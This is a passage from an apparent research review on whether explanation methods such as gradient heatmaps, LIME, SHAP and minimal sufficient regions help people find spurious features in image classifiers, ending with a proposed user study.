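| Visible, suspected, in the image | Tag on X-rays and dogs; SHAP on chest X-rays | Explanations highlight it, but some also do so when the model ignores it |
| Visible, not suspected, in the image | Husky and wolf; dog breeds; birds | People learn it when errors draw attention to it, and often miss it otherwise |
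| Visible, not in the image | Red patch on sheep; computer-drawn shapes | The heatmap can't point to it; a trained detector can sometimes tell |
| Hard to see | Background blur | Gradient heatmaps fail even when researchers know the feature |

The husky and dog-breed results differ, although participants in both cases had not been told about the spurious feature. With huskies and wolves, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so participants had clear evidence that it wasn't recognising the animal and could use the heatmaps to find out what it was using instead. They also had to predict its answers, which made them look for a rule. The dog-breed participants only had to decide whether to recommend a model.

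The bird study fits this account. Practitioners found the cactus because it caused errors, but overlooked the water, which caused none. Explanations seem to help people most when they already know that something is wrong, so they may be less useful for a classifier with high accuracy. Engineers can bring out such a classifier's errors by collecting images in which the usual background is missing.

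Knowing about a feature also helps people choose images that contain it. Someone who doesn't suspect a hospital tag may look at twenty X-rays that don't have one and reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong with the classifier.

### Untested with people

Adebayo and colleagues in 2022, Colin and colleagues, and Balayn and colleagues ran planted-feature studies with people, but none of these studies showed participants superpixel explanations or minimal sufficient regions. Sun and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, but without people. The 2016 husky and wolf study used LIME, but had no separate control group. Shitole and colleagues showed students several sufficient regions, but the network had no planted feature, so the students had no known fault to find.

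The result for patches is hard to predict from the gradient studies. Patches are easier to recognise than scattered pixels, and Sun and colleagues found that SHAP's superpixels covered small tags well. But automatic segmentation separated the tag from its surroundings in only a quarter of the examples that Adebayo and colleagues tested. If a patch contains both a tag and part of a hand, a viewer could easily think it shows just the hand.

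Searching for a sufficient region should also give fewer false alarms than a gradient heatmap, because a region that passes the one-unit test can't contain a tag that makes no difference. But a person who sees only one region may miss the tag, as with the snow in the wolf photograph.

A suitable experiment would combine the flawed and normal models of Adebayo and colleagues with the separate participant groups and uninformative maps of Colin and colleagues. One group would see LIME patches, another a single minimal sufficient region, and another several regions. No group would get a hint about the planted feature. Participants would name any feature they suspect the model wrongly relies on, and the researchers would count how many identify the planted feature in the flawed model and how many wrongly report a problem in the normal one.
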